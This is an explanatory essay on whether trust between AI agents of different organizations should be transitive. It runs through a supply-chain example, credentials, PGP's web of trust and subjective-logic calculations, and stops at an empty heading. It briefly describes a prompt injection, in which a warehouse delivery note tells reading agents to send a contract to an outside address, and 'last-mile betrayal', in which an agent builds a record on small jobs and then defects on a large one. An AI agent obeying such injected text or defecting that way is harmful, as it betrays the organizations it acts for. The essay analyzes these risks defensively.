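# Should trust between AI agents be transitive across organizations?

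## What it means to trust another organization's agent and its contacts

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and take actions on someone's behalf. Companies first used agents on their own documents and code. Some now let them deal with suppliers, customers and service firms. If the other side also runs an agent, that agent will have its own contacts. Trust is transitive if A trusts C because A trusts B and B trusts C. Whether trust between agents should work that way when A, B and C are separate organizations is a question of both security engineering and who is accountable to whom.

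Suppose a buyer's agent orders 2,000 valves from a supplier's agent. The supplier's agent books a truck through a carrier's agent, and the carrier's agent reserves a night's storage through a warehouse's agent. Each step is a hop, so the supplier is one hop from the buyer, the carrier two and the warehouse three. Someone at the buyer has vetted the supplier and approved its agent, which makes the supplier a partner. Nobody at the buyer has vetted the carrier or the warehouse. Their agents are contacts, which are agents that a partner's agent deals with, directly or through other agents, but that the buyer has not approved.

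This may not matter at first, since people who order parts by phone don't usually vet the trucking firm either. Then the carrier's agent asks the buyer's agent for an unloading slot on Thursday and the gate code. The warehouse's agent reports, through the carrier and the supplier, that the pallets are overweight and that somebody must approve a $600 handling charge. The buyer's agent has to decide whether to share the code and whether to approve the charge. If it refuses every request, the valves stay in the warehouse, but if it accepts them all because the supplier is in good standing, it extends much of the supplier's trust to two firms the buyer has never examined.

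A complete chain of four agents is still unusual. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government based on consultations with firms in several industries, found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another in mid-2026. But parts of the chain are already in use. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within preset limits, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates and book trucks for DHL, Ryder and Flexport. In both cases the other side is still largely human. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (July 2026) described agents closing deals at scale while companies were still working out how much authority to give them. Once a supplier or trucking firm uses an agent of its own, the chain exists, even if nobody meant to build it. The firm on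 the other end may not find out because, as Reid and colleagues point out, nobody can enforce disclosure.

### Agents, principals and credentials

An agent's language model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), contrasts agents with older software, where a click or a completed form expresses a definite instruction. An agent may have only a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice from which to work out what somebody wants and how much authority that person has given.

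An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. The supplier's agent acts for the supplier, even while filling the buyer's order, and it does not always act as the supplier intended. Reid and colleagues describe a gap between what a principal meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it at the time. They also observe that an agent, unlike an employee, faces no real consequences for breaking the organization's rules. A buyer that checks the supplier's accounts, references and management therefore learns less about the supplier's agent than about the supplier's sales staff.

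The same study separates trust, a stance one party takes toward another, from trustworthiness, the property that would justify that stance. The buyer controls only its own trust. Credentials are meant to give it some evidence of the other party's trustworthiness, but that evidence is narrower than people tend to assume.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what they may do. In South's account, a service that receives a request needs to know whether this agent may take this action for this principal at this time, which authentication alone can't establish.

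The usual tool for authentication is the digital signature. Each party keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Only the holder of the secret key can sign a message with it, and anyone can check the signature with the published key. A certificate is a signed statement by an authority that a given key belongs to a given name. If the carrier's agent signs its request for a slot and shows a certificate from an authority that the buyer accepts, the buyer can be confident that the request came from a holder of the carrier's key and that nobody altered it on the way. The buyer cannot conclude from this that the request is honest or sensible. Similarly, Reid and colleagues note that a signature on an activity log proves only that the signer has committed to the record, not that the action happened.

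Authorization often relies on a token, a digital credential that states what its holder may do, and often for whom and until when. Many tokens work like a hotel key card, which opens certain doors until checkout no matter who carries it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, warns that these "bearer" tokens do not prove identity, that any person or program that obtains one can use it, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. It recommends tokens that expire quickly, permit little and work at only one service, and methods that tie a token to its rightful holder's cryptographic key.

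All of this works best inside a single trust domain, a set of systems whose identities one authority issues and governs. The buyer's company is one trust domain and the supplier's is another. South finds that existing standards serve agents well within one domain, where the same administrators manage identities and set policy, but that significant gaps appear when agents cross into other domains or delegate tasks to agents there. Part of the reason is that some identity systems verify a program by relying on knowledge and control of the machines it runs on, and the buyer has no such knowledge or control of the warehouse's machines. The gaps have drawn considerable attention. NIST published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

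The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, such as the buyer's stock database. The Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) lets agents from different vendors find each other, delegate tasks and exchange results. In *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Rijo (2026) counted only 5 of 22 AI firms using it.

### What travels along the chain

A message from down the chain may bring the buyer an identity claim, authority to act, and text that influences the next agent. Because these often arrive together, the buyer can easily check one and assume it has checked all three.

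When the carrier's agent requests an unloading slot, the buyer needs to know that the agent belongs to the carrier and that the supplier hired the carrier for this job. A certificate can settle the first claim, but the buyer needs the supplier to confirm the second. A partner introduces a contact by vouching for its identity or its reliability, which are separate claims. The buyer has weaker grounds for trusting the warehouse. The supplier may never have heard of it, in which case the introduction comes from the carrier, whose own standing with the buyer depends on an introduction.

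Authority is a separate matter. Giving another agent authority to act on one's behalf is called delegation. Suppose the buyer has given the supplier's agent a token for booking unloading slots at the plant, and the supplier's agent wants the carrier's agent to do the booking. The carrier needs one slot on Thursday, not the supplier's standing right to book. South calls the difficulty here a transitive trust problem. The system at the end of the chain, here the buyer's dock schedule, must be able to verify every delegation back to whoever first granted the authority, not just the last agent to present a credential. Otherwise the buyer sees a well-formed request from an agent it doesn't know and cannot tell whether anyone was entitled to send that agent.

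An agent can also gain authority without receiving a token. The warehouse's agent has no access to the buyer's account, but the supplier's agent can add charges to the buyer's invoice. If the warehouse's agent asks for the $600 and the supplier's agent adds it to the invoice, the warehouse has in effect used a permission that nobody gave it. Security engineers call a program in the supplier's agent's position a "confused deputy". Reid and colleagues list this among the failures to expect when agents pass work to one another, because an agent tends to treat a request it receives as already approved.

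The text that agents pass along can also carry a prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. This can happen because an agent's model processes data and instructions in the same way and does not reliably keep them apart. For example, a delivery note from the warehouse might include a line telling any agent that reads it to send the purchase contract to an outside address. If the carrier's agent copies the note into a status report and the supplier's agent passes the report on, the line reaches the buyer even though the warehouse sent the buyer nothing.

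The text can do damage even when it isn't hostile. Two firms can use the same form but mean different things by a field marked "deadline". The warehouse might mean the hour when the pallets leave, and the buyer the hour when they arrive. Reid and colleagues note that such misunderstandings are silent, since each agent acts correctly on its own reading. They also cite a study by Barrak of a chain of three agents, one to plan, one to execute and one to criticize. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. A commercial chain assembled one booking at a time may not include a critic.

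The buyer can reject the carrier's certificate and refuse its tokens, but it cannot so easily refuse the carrier's words, because they arrive inside messages the supplier has properly signed. A rule that the buyer's agent deals only with approved partners limits whose identity the agent accepts and who may act on the buyer's systems, but it does very little to limit what the agent reads. To that extent, the buyer began relying on the carrier and the warehouse when it approved the supplier, whether or not it had a policy on the matter.

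### Who governs the chain

How much the buyer can do about this depends on the rules the organizations share. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organization runs every agent. If a single conglomerate owned the manufacturer, the valve maker, the trucks and the warehouse, it could write each agent's instructions, set its permissions, read its logs and shut it down. It would know every agent directly, so it could base its trust on their provenance. Things would still go wrong, because agents can act faster than people can review and can together produce outcomes that none would produce alone, but the conglomerate wouldn't need another company's consent for any remedy.

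Under federated governance, several organizations keep their own agents and accept shared rules. An agreement sets out each organization's commitments and who pays when something fails, and shared infrastructure provides things such as message formats and a common way to check identities. The study compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because both countries work within one international framework.

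The deploying organization can no longer inspect the other side's agent, see how its owner has configured it, or learn which language model it uses unless the agreement requires disclosure. Its logs cover only its own side, and it cannot test the combined system by itself. It also loses the power to undo what its agent has done. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorizes its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, notices partway through a slow negotiation that it meant $10,000, and corrects the figure in its own systems. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Inside a single firm, somebody would cancel the order. Here the seller may already have shipped the goods, and the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

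Nobody governs an open environment as a whole. An organization still controls its own agent, but it cannot require the other party to identity itself, disclose anything or follow any standard. It may not be able to tell whose agent it has met, or whether it has met an agent at all. A misunderstanding and an attack can look the same. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, for example, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human principals. For this tier, the study recommends starting from distrust, and containing and verifying every interaction.

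In the valve order, the buyer's and warehouse's agents meet in an open environment, not the federated tier, unless a common set of rules covers all four firms. The tier depends on what binds the two agents that are interacting, and no contract binds the buyer to the warehouse. The buyer has a contract with the supplier, the supplier has one with the carrier, and the carrier has one with the warehouse, but however good those contracts are, each binds only the two firms that signed it. If the warehouse's agent causes a loss, the buyer will probably have to claim against the supplier, the supplier against the carrier, and the carrier against the warehouse, even though the message that caused the loss may have come up the same chain in seconds.

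## Separating the kinds of trust before deciding what passes on

In the valve order, each contract binds only the two firms that signed it. But the buyer trusts the supplier and the supplier trusts the carrier, so perhaps the buyer can trust the carrier too. Computer scientists have argued over that inference since the 1990s, partly because they use "trust" to mean different things. Some kinds of trust pass along a chain whether or not anyone wants them to, while others pass only under conditions the buyer can check.

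### Why trust does not pass on by itself

In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, a paper from a 1996 workshop on security protocols, Christianson and Harbison (1997) objected that automatic transitivity would let B add to the list of things A trusts without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. They called this "unintensional transitivity". They had in mind commercial firms that share data and resources across organizational boundaries, with no natural hierarchy above them. Public-key cryptography suits such firms because each can decide for itself whose keys and statements to accept, a choice that automatic transitivity would take away.

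*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) developed the objection, arguing that people trust because they lack knowledge. The buyer can't inspect the supplier's systems, so it takes the supplier's word and risks being wrong. If it could be certain, it wouldn't need to trust. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a visitor may feel safe in a room with a shackled psychopath but doesn't trust the psychopath. A good system should therefore require as little trust as possible and let its users see what they are trusting. If trust is transitive, and the supplier decides to trust a trucking firm that the buyer regards as a thief, the buyer ends up trusting the thief too. The supplier may keep its list of subcontractors confidential, so the buyer may find out only after the valves are gone.

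Certificates can spread trust in the same way. Suppose one certificate authority has two others beneath it, each with its own clients. A client on the left wants the public key of a client on the right. Its own authority doesn't have the key, so it relies on the authority at the top, which relies on the one on the right. The client chose one authority but must now trust all three. The same is true for every client who wants a key from the other side, so eventually everyone must trust the whole tree.

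None of this proves that trust isn't transitive, since an unwelcome conclusion may still be correct. Christianson tackles that question by writing out a proof of transitivity and looking for the step that fails. Say that A trusts B about a statement X if, whenever A believes that B says X, A believes X. (For software, Christianson allows "believes" to mean "is authorised to act as if".) Now suppose that A trusts B, that A believes B trusts C, and that C tells A that X. To give the proof every chance, Christianson splits A's trust in B into two assumptions that are stronger together: A takes B to be honest, so that B believes what B says, and competent, so that what B believes is true. A then reasons as follows:

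1. C said X.
2. If B knew what A knows, B would also believe that C said X.
3. B trusts C, so B would believe X.
4. B is competent, so X is true.

A now believes X because C said it, which is what trusting C means. But the proof never uses the assumption that B is honest. It would work equally well if B were a liar, so something must be wrong.

The mistake is in step 2. C said X to A, but A cannot work out from this what C would have said to B. In Christianson's counterexample, Carol holds a backup of the key to Bob's account in the cloud. She faces a fatal loss of power while Bob is offline, and she must either broadcast the key, so that Bob can still get it, or destroy it, so that nobody else can. Bob's security policy determines which she does, but Alice doesn't know the policy. Carol asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain long number. Bob will understand that Carol has destroyed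 the key, but Alice thinks the number is the key. Alice trusts Bob, Bob trusts Carol, and Carol did what Bob wanted, yet Alice ends up with a false belief without Bob having told her anything.

Agents in a supply chain can misunderstand each other even without a secret code, because two firms may read a word like "deadline" differently. For example, if the carrier's agent calls a load "released", the supplier's agent may know that the truck is still waiting for a payment to clear, while the buyer's agent expects the load that afternoon.

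The counterexample shows that the inference can fail, though not that it usually does, so a program should not apply it automatically. Christianson instead defines A's trust in B as covering what B says to A. Trust can still spread, but only if A chooses to add the assumption that what B says to someone else counts too.

Christianson also concludes that trust depends on how A sees the world, not only on how the world is. Alice may trust Heosphoros and distrust Hesperos without realizing that they are the same person. (The names are Greek for the morning star and the evening star, both of which are Venus.) Similarly, a buyer might refuse to deal with a trucking firm and then accept it under a new name. The supplier's view of the carrier also depends on the supplier's own position. Christianson notes that someone may trust a party they don't consider trustworthy because an insurer will cover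 the loss. If its insurance pays for late loads, the supplier can reasonably tolerate a careless carrier. The buyer has no such insurance, and its production line stops when the valves are late.

### Reliance does pass on

Christianson distinguishes trust from reliance, which is transitive. If the buyer relies on the supplier to deliver valves, and the supplier relies on the carrier to move them, the buyer relies on the carrier, even if the buyer has never heard of the carrier. In the philosophy paper *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, Alfano (2015) also says that reliance is, as a matter of fact, transitive.

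You can rely on someone without trusting them if you can check their work. In Christianson's example, Bob can certify that Alice's software meets a security standard, but Alice cannot. Bob has Carol run the tests. Alice relies on both of them, but the tests are public, so if she has the skill she can run them herself and see whether Bob was right to sign. She doesn't need to know that Carol was involved. Similarly, if the buyer weighs the pallets on arrival before paying the $600 handling charge, it still relies on the warehouse to store the valves, but it no longer has to trust the warehouse about their weight.

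Many security engineers nevertheless say that trust is transitive. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, states this view on an undated lecture slide, *Transitive Trust*. He says that A ends up trusting whomever B trusts, often without knowing it, and that the whole arrangement is only as secure as its weakest link. His example is single sign-on, which lets a person log in at one place and use services elsewhere. *Misunderstanding Trust* (2012), a post on a security blog, defends transitivity at more length. It responds to Peter Biddle, a Microsoft developer, who had argued that trusting a pilot to fly doesn't mean trusting the pilot with a gun. The post replies that this example only switches contexts, and that trust is transitive within a single context. Suppose that passengers trust a pilot to fly the plane, and the pilot trusts a chimpanzee to fly it and takes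 a nap. The passengers' lives then depend on the chimpanzee, whatever they think about it.

That is true, but Christianson and Harbison would not deny it. They ask whether A has accepted C, or has reason to, while Bellovin's slide and the blog post are about whether C can harm A. The passengers have not accepted the chimpanzee, and would object if they knew about it. The post nearly concedes the point when it ends by recommending that engineers say "relies on" instead of "trusts", because reliance is obviously transitive. A reader's comment on the post quotes NIST's guidelines on public cloud computing, which state that trust is often not transitive and that a cloud provider should therefore disclose its subcontractors before the customer signs. Someone who thought trust was transitive in Bellovin's sense would want the same disclosure.

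So the two sides largely agree about the facts, and each has a useful warning for the buyer. A compromised warehouse could harm the buyer even if the buyer refuses to trust it. But that exposure is no reason to believe what the warehouse's agent says.

The weakest-link rule doesn't fit every chain, though. Christianson points out that Carol may be able to break Bob's security policy but not Alice's, even if Bob can break Alice's. A careless warehouse could lose the supplier's price list without affecting the buyer. The rule fits single sign-on because each service relies on another to verify who has logged in, so a failure at one exposes the rest. Where every link can fail separately, the rule overestimates the chain's reliability, because the chance that at least one link fails is higher than the chance that the weakest one does.

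### Doing a job well and judging others well

In the blog post's second example, you need brain surgery and trust a surgeon who has performed over 300 operations. That surgeon trusts a colleague who has performed six. If trust were transitive, you would trust the colleague too, but you don't. The post addresses this problem by giving trust a level between 0 and 1. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) similarly describes trust as transitive "albeit with some reduction".

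Levels help, but trust also differs in kind. Trusting a surgeon to operate is different from trusting the surgeon to choose other surgeons. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, calls the first functional trust and the second referral trust. If Alice asks Bob to recommend a mechanic, and Bob recommends Eric, then Alice needs referral trust in Bob and Bob needs functional trust in Eric. Bob doesn't need to be a good mechanic himself. If Bob doesn't know a mechanic but knows that Claire does, he needs referral trust in Claire. In a valid chain of trust, every link is referral trust except the last, which is functional trust.

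Jøsang adds that the links must concern the same thing. If Alice would leave her child with Bob, and Bob takes his car to Eric, it doesn't follow that Alice should trust Eric with either a child or a car. The last link may be narrower than the earlier ones, but not wider, so someone who is good at recommending mechanics can recommend a person to change a wheel.

When the buyer approved the supplier, it presumably looked at whether the supplier makes good valves and delivers them on time. This is evidence for functional trust, but it gives the buyer little evidence about whether the supplier chooses good carriers, and none about whether the supplier can tell which carriers are good at choosing warehouses. A chain to the warehouse requires referral trust in the supplier, referral trust in the carrier and functional trust in the warehouse. The buyer has not collected evidence for the first of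 these, on which the other two depend. It may have some without realizing it, since the staff at its receiving dock will know how often the supplier's past carriers arrived late or damaged the goods.

Even a chain that follows Jøsang's rules can mislead. Christianson describes a garage that Bob recommends to Alice because it has always looked after his car superbly. Bob is honest, and he is right to trust the garage with his own car. But Carol, who runs the garage, would like to go out with Bob, so she takes more trouble over his car than she will over Alice's. Each link is of the right kind and the task is the same, but Bob's experience isn't representative of the service Alice will get. Commercial recommendations routinely have this weakness. A carrier that gets forty loads a week from a supplier has every reason to treat the supplier well, but much less reason to take trouble over a buyer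 who receives one of those loads.

### Task, stakes and consent

Even when the links are of the right kinds, the buyer should treat the supplier's trust in the carrier as grounds for its own only if the task is the same, the stakes are comparable, and the buyer has agreed to extend its trust this way.

"The same task" is hard to define precisely. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, propose that organizations write down the particular claim someone will rely on, instead of asking whether an agent's identity or records are trustworthy in general. For the gate code, the record would state that the supplier's agent claims the carrier's agent may have the code for one delivery on Thursday, that the buyer relies on this claim, and that the claim crosses from the supplier's trust domain to the buyer's. It would list what the claim depends on, such as the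 booking and the carrier's certificate. It would also name an adverse event, perhaps that the supplier dismisses the carrier on Wednesday, and state how the buyer would check for this and who would settle a dispute. The design is conceptual, and Li and Xia have not tested it on a working system. Still, filling in the record would expose a common gap, since a supplier that can vouch for the carrier's driving may have no view on whether the carrier's agent keeps gate codes safe.

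The stakes matter because trust involves a decision as well as an estimate. Jøsang describes a fire drill in which people must climb down from a third-floor window on an old, worn rope. Most would refuse, but in a real fire they would use the same rope. Jøsang calls the estimate "reliability trust" and the willingness to depend on it "decision trust". The supplier can pass on an estimate of how reliable the carrier is, but not its decision to use the carrier, because that decision reflected what the supplier stood to lose. The security writer Bruce Schneier, whom Christianson quotes, would trust a friend to repay $10 but not $10,000. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. It defines reputation as a public record of reliability and trust as a private threshold that depends on context. An agent with an excellent reputation may still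 fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task.

An agent may also build a good record on small jobs deliberately, so that it can defect when the stakes are high. Reid and colleagues include this strategy, "last-mile betrayal", among those they expect agents to use in bargaining. An agent's honesty about twenty $50 charges is some evidence that it will be honest about the next one, but rather weaker evidence that it will be honest about a $50,000 charge.

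*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which is mainly about robots, describes how a person's consent becomes less specific and less valid as agents delegate onward. Each agent acts on its own interpretation of what the last one wanted, and circumstances change in the meantime. If the buyer agreed in March that the supplier could use "its usual carriers", it is unclear whether that covers a firm the supplier hires in October. To avoid having a person approve every truck, the buyer could agree in advance that any carrier the supplier names may book an unloading slot, and require a new decision for anything else. But the buyer still needs to know that there is a carrier, which is another reason for the disclosure that NIST recommends.

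A guarantee can replace some of this. Christianson mentions Trust*, which is transitive because each party underwrites the next. If the supplier promises to pay for whatever the carrier breaks, the buyer needs to know only whether the supplier can and will pay. This works well for damaged valves and late deliveries, but badly for a leaked contract or a stolen gate code, because money doesn't make them secret again.

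In some communities, trust extends reliably from each member to every other. *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, also by Alfano, treats this as an ideal that few groups meet, and finds that those that do tend to be small, with three to fifteen members. A supplier with hundreds of subcontractors will not meet it, though a handful of firms that have traded for years might.

### Putting numbers on a chain

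An agent that has to decide in a fraction of a second needs these judgments in a form it can compute. One widely used method is subjective logic, which Jøsang introduced around 1999. It records an opinion about a statement as three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the statement is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. Unlike a single score, this distinguishes a carrier with an enormous record, half of it bad (0.5, 0.5, 0), from one that nobody knows anything about (0, 0, 1).

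The numbers can be calculated from counts of past experiences. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) gives the standard conversion, in which p good experiences and n bad ones produce a belief of p/(p+n+2), a disbelief of n/(p+n+2) and an uncertainty of 2/(p+n+2). If the supplier has records of 38 loads that the carrier handled, 36 of them well, the supplier's functional trust in the carrier is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). If the buyer has seen how 18 of the supplier's recommendations turned out, and 16 were good, the buyer's referral trust in the supplier is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

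To combine them, subjective logic uses a discounting rule. If A's opinion of B as a recommender is (b1, d1, u1), and B's opinion of C is (b2, d2, u2), then A's derived opinion of C is

(b1·b2, b1·d2, d1 + u1 + b1·u2).

A adopts B's opinion in proportion to A's belief in B's judgment, and the rest becomes uncertainty. For the carrier, belief is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, disbelief is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and uncertainty is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24.

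The warehouse is one link further away. Suppose the carrier's opinion of the warehouse is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and the supplier's referral trust in the carrier is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The supplier's derived opinion of the warehouse is (0.72, 0.04, 0.24). Discounting this by the buyer's referral trust in the supplier gives the buyer's opinion, (0.576, 0.032, 0.392). Reversing the conversion shows how much direct experience each opinion is equivalent to.

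| Opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Equivalent experiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From direct dealings | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 38 |
| Through one recommender | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 6.3 |
| Through two recommenders | 0.576 | 0.032 | 0.392 | 3.1 |

Belief remains 18 times disbelief at every step of the chain. The warehouse looks no worse to the buyer than to those closer to it, but the buyer knows much less about it, and a rule for the buyer's agent should account for this. The agent might accept an uncertainty of 0.24 for an unloading slot, which it can easily cancel, but refuse it for the gate code.

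Many systems require a single probability, and the conversion can hide the uncertainty again. Subjective logic adds a share of the uncertainty to the belief. That share, the "base rate", is the probability one would assign to a carrier or warehouse with no record. This general assumption can turn a comfortable score into a worrying one even when the evidence about a particular warehouse stays the same. With a base rate of 0.5, the warehouse scores 0.576 + 0.5 × 0.392, or about 0.77. With a base rate of 0.1, it scores about 0.62.

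Škorić and colleagues object that the discounting rule multiplies opinions when it should multiply evidence, which gives odd results. In the valve order, the buyer's derived opinion of the carrier can never carry more weight than 8 experiences, even if the supplier has seen the carrier handle 100,000 loads. They would instead scale the evidence by a factor that reflects the buyer's trust in the supplier. If that factor were 0.8, the supplier's 38 loads would count as about 30, and the buyer's uncertainty would be 0.06, a quarter of what the standard rule gives.

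Which rule is better depends on whether the buyer can check the count. If the supplier shares signed delivery records, ignoring most of them seems wasteful. If the buyer has only the supplier's word, the ceiling is useful because an agent gains very little by exaggerating its experience. The cautious rule looks like the safer default between organizations that can't see each other's logs.

### Where the opinions come from

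The arithmetic is easier than finding reliable inputs. Reid and colleagues say trust in another agent can rest on direct knowledge of it, a third party that vouches for it, or inference from its behavior, which the agent can manipulate. Functional trust can draw on any of these. Referral trust is harder to establish because the buyer learns whether a recommendation was good only if it then deals with the recommended firm and can tell how that went. Eighteen known outcomes from one supplier would be a good record. A new partner has none, so the buyer's referral trust in it is (0, 0, 1), and the trust derived from any of its recommendations is also (0, 0, 1).

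Jøsang recommends that referrals rest only on first-hand experience and that agents pass them along unaltered. The supplier's agent should forward the carrier's own opinion of the warehouse rather than present a view derived from it as its own. Otherwise, the supplier may rate a warehouse highly because the carrier does, while the carrier does so because it heard good things from the supplier. An agent should also reject any opinion with an uncertainty of zero. Under the conversion from counts, such an opinion implies infinite evidence, so it will overwhelm every other opinion the agent combines with it.

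Combining opinions from several sources causes the most trouble. Suppose two partners each give the buyer grounds for an opinion of (0.72, 0.04, 0.24) about the carrier. If their experiences are independent, subjective logic adds up the evidence, and the buyer's uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.14. If both partners read the same rating site, the second adds no new evidence and the uncertainty should stay at 0.24, but the formula still gives 0.14. *PaTAS* (2025), which uses subjective logic to track trust through neural networks, describes several ways of combining opinions. The choice depends on whether the sources are correlated or independent, and somebody still has to know which they are.

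A trust calculation can even count one source twice. In an example from Škorić and colleagues, Bob tests the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and again on Tuesday, then reports to Alice, who has only moderate confidence in him. If Alice discounts his combined result, her uncertainty is 0.449. If she discounts each day's result separately and then combines them, it is 0.345. The data are the same, but the second method counts her opinion of Bob twice. An agent that understood this could make itself more convincing by splitting one report into several. The standard precaution is to arrange the calculation so that each link appears only once. In some networks that is impossible without discarding links, and Škorić and colleagues designed their replacement rule partly to avoid this.

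Agents also have a source of dependence that ordinary trading firms don't. Two unconnected suppliers may use the same language model to assess carriers, and the model may make the same mistake for both. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models' errors are correlated, especially when the models are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models labeling the same items was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

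Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a weaker error correlation of 0.21 in their main panel, which still reduced ten judges to the equivalent of about 3.5 independent ones. The usual approximation is that n judges with an average error correlation of r are worth n/(1 + (n−1)r) independent judges. By that formula, three introducing agents whose errors were as correlated as those of the nine-model panel would be worth about 1.7. The models in these experiments graded answers, not trading partners, so the exact figures may not carry over. But any rule that counts introducers, such as the one in the email encryption program PGP, will overstate how much independent support an agent has if its introducers tend to make the same errors.

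Choosing partners whose agents run on different companies' models only partly helps, because Hossain and colleagues found especially strong dependence among the most accurate models, including those from different providers. They recommend using a small set of cases with known answers to measure how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share. A buyer could keep a list of carriers and warehouses whose conduct it knows well and ask its partners' agents to assess them. If two agents are wrong about the same firms, the buyer should not treat their later recommendations as independent.

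## Accepting introductions, and what happened to PGP's web of trust

Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting and signing email, in 1991. Anyone can create a key and put any name on it, so before writing to a stranger, a user must check that the key with the stranger's name on it is genuine. Rival systems gave that job to a hierarchy of certificate authorities, but Zimmermann let users do it for each other. If Bob has checked Carol's passport and her key, he can sign the key, and anyone who trusts Bob to check carefully can use it without meeting Carol. Bob is then an introducer, and Zimmermann called the network of such signatures the web of trust.

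A buyer that takes a supplier's word about a carrier's agent is accepting the same kind of introduction. PGP users have more than thirty years of experience with such introductions. Their public network lost most of its remaining usefulness in 2019, but Debian, a free software project, still runs a smaller one.

### Being sure of a key and trusting its owner

PGP separates the validity of a key from trust in its owner. O'Reilly's *Trust, Validity, and Authority*, a book chapter on PGP, calls a key valid if it really belongs to the person who claims to own it. Trust is the user's opinion of how well that person checks other people's keys, which is a narrow form of referral trust. According to the chapter, even specialists sometimes confuse the two. Alice may be certain that a key is Blake's, because he read its fingerprint to her in person, and still think that he would sign other people's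 keys without checking them.

GnuPG, a free program that follows the same standard as PGP, asks its user to rate each key's owner as an introducer. According to GnuPG's *Validating other keys on your public keyring*, the possible ratings are unknown, none, marginal and full. Full trust means the owner's signature on a key "would be as good as your own". Every new key starts at unknown, even if the user is certain who owns it. GnuPG stores the ratings in a private database on the user's computer and leaves them out when it exports a key.

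Hal Finney, a programmer who discussed PGP's design with Zimmermann during its development, recalled in *Transitive trust and MLM* (1996) that Zimmermann insisted "trust is not transitive". To trust Bob's signatures, Alice has to judge whether he is careful with them. To trust everyone Bob trusts, she would also need to know how well he judges other people's carefulness, which takes much more insight into Bob. Finney also gave a social reason for keeping trust ratings private. People might take offense on learning that a friend didn't trust them, or feel pressure to declare trust in somebody powerful, and the ratings would then mean very little.

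Users often overestimate how much trust passes along the chain. *Documentation of trust model* (Goutte-Gattat, 2017) gives an example in which Alice signs Bob's key and fully trusts him, Bob signs Carol's key and fully trusts her, and Carol signs David's key. Alice's program accepts Bob's key and Carol's, but not David's, because Alice has never rated Carol as an introducer. Bob's trust in Carol makes no difference, and Alice doesn't know about it.

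That is GnuPG's "classic" model. Trust signatures, added later, let a user certify both that a key is Carol's and that Carol is a good introducer. If Alice and Bob had used them, Alice's program would have accepted David's key. GnuPG's current default, described in *How to change the configuration*, recognizes both kinds of signature, but an ordinary signature still certifies only identity. Transitive trust is therefore available to users who deliberately choose it, which is close to what Christianson recommended.

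### How GnuPG counts introductions

Under the classic rule, with the default settings that GnuPG documents, a key is valid if it meets two conditions:

1. The user has signed it personally, or it carries a signature from one fully trusted introducer or from three marginally trusted ones. The introducers' own keys must be valid too.
2. The path of signatures from the user's key to this one is at most five steps long.

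The user can change any of these numbers. Suppose the buyer has checked and signed the supplier's key. The supplier has signed the keys of a carrier, a customs broker and an inspection firm, and all three have signed the warehouse's key. The buyer's ratings of these firms as introducers determine which keys the buyer's program accepts.

| The buyer's ratings | Keys of carrier, broker and inspector | Warehouse's key |
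|---|---|---|
| No ratings yet | Unknown | Unknown |
| Supplier: full | Valid | Unknown |
| Supplier: full; carrier and broker: marginal | Valid | Marginal |
| Supplier: full; carrier, broker and inspector: marginal | Valid | Valid |

In the first row, the buyer is sure of the supplier's key but accepts nothing on the supplier's word. In the second, acceptance extends by only one step. The warehouse's key becomes valid only when the buyer has rated three of the firms that vouch for it. Because that key is three steps away, a buyer that set the maximum path to two would still reject it. GnuPG's developers test their program with a network that has this structure.

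The example also shows a weakness in counting introducers. The warehouse has three, but the buyer knows their keys only through the supplier. A thief who stole the supplier's key could create three new keys, sign them in the names of the carrier, the broker and the inspector, and use them to vouch for a warehouse that doesn't exist. If the buyer rated those three firms after receiving the false keys, it would count three introductions that all came from the thief. GnuPG does not check whether introducers reached the user by separate routes. A buyer that copies its rule for agents should require at least one route that avoids the supplier, or a check of its own, before accepting a key for anything important.

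### How far the web of trust reached

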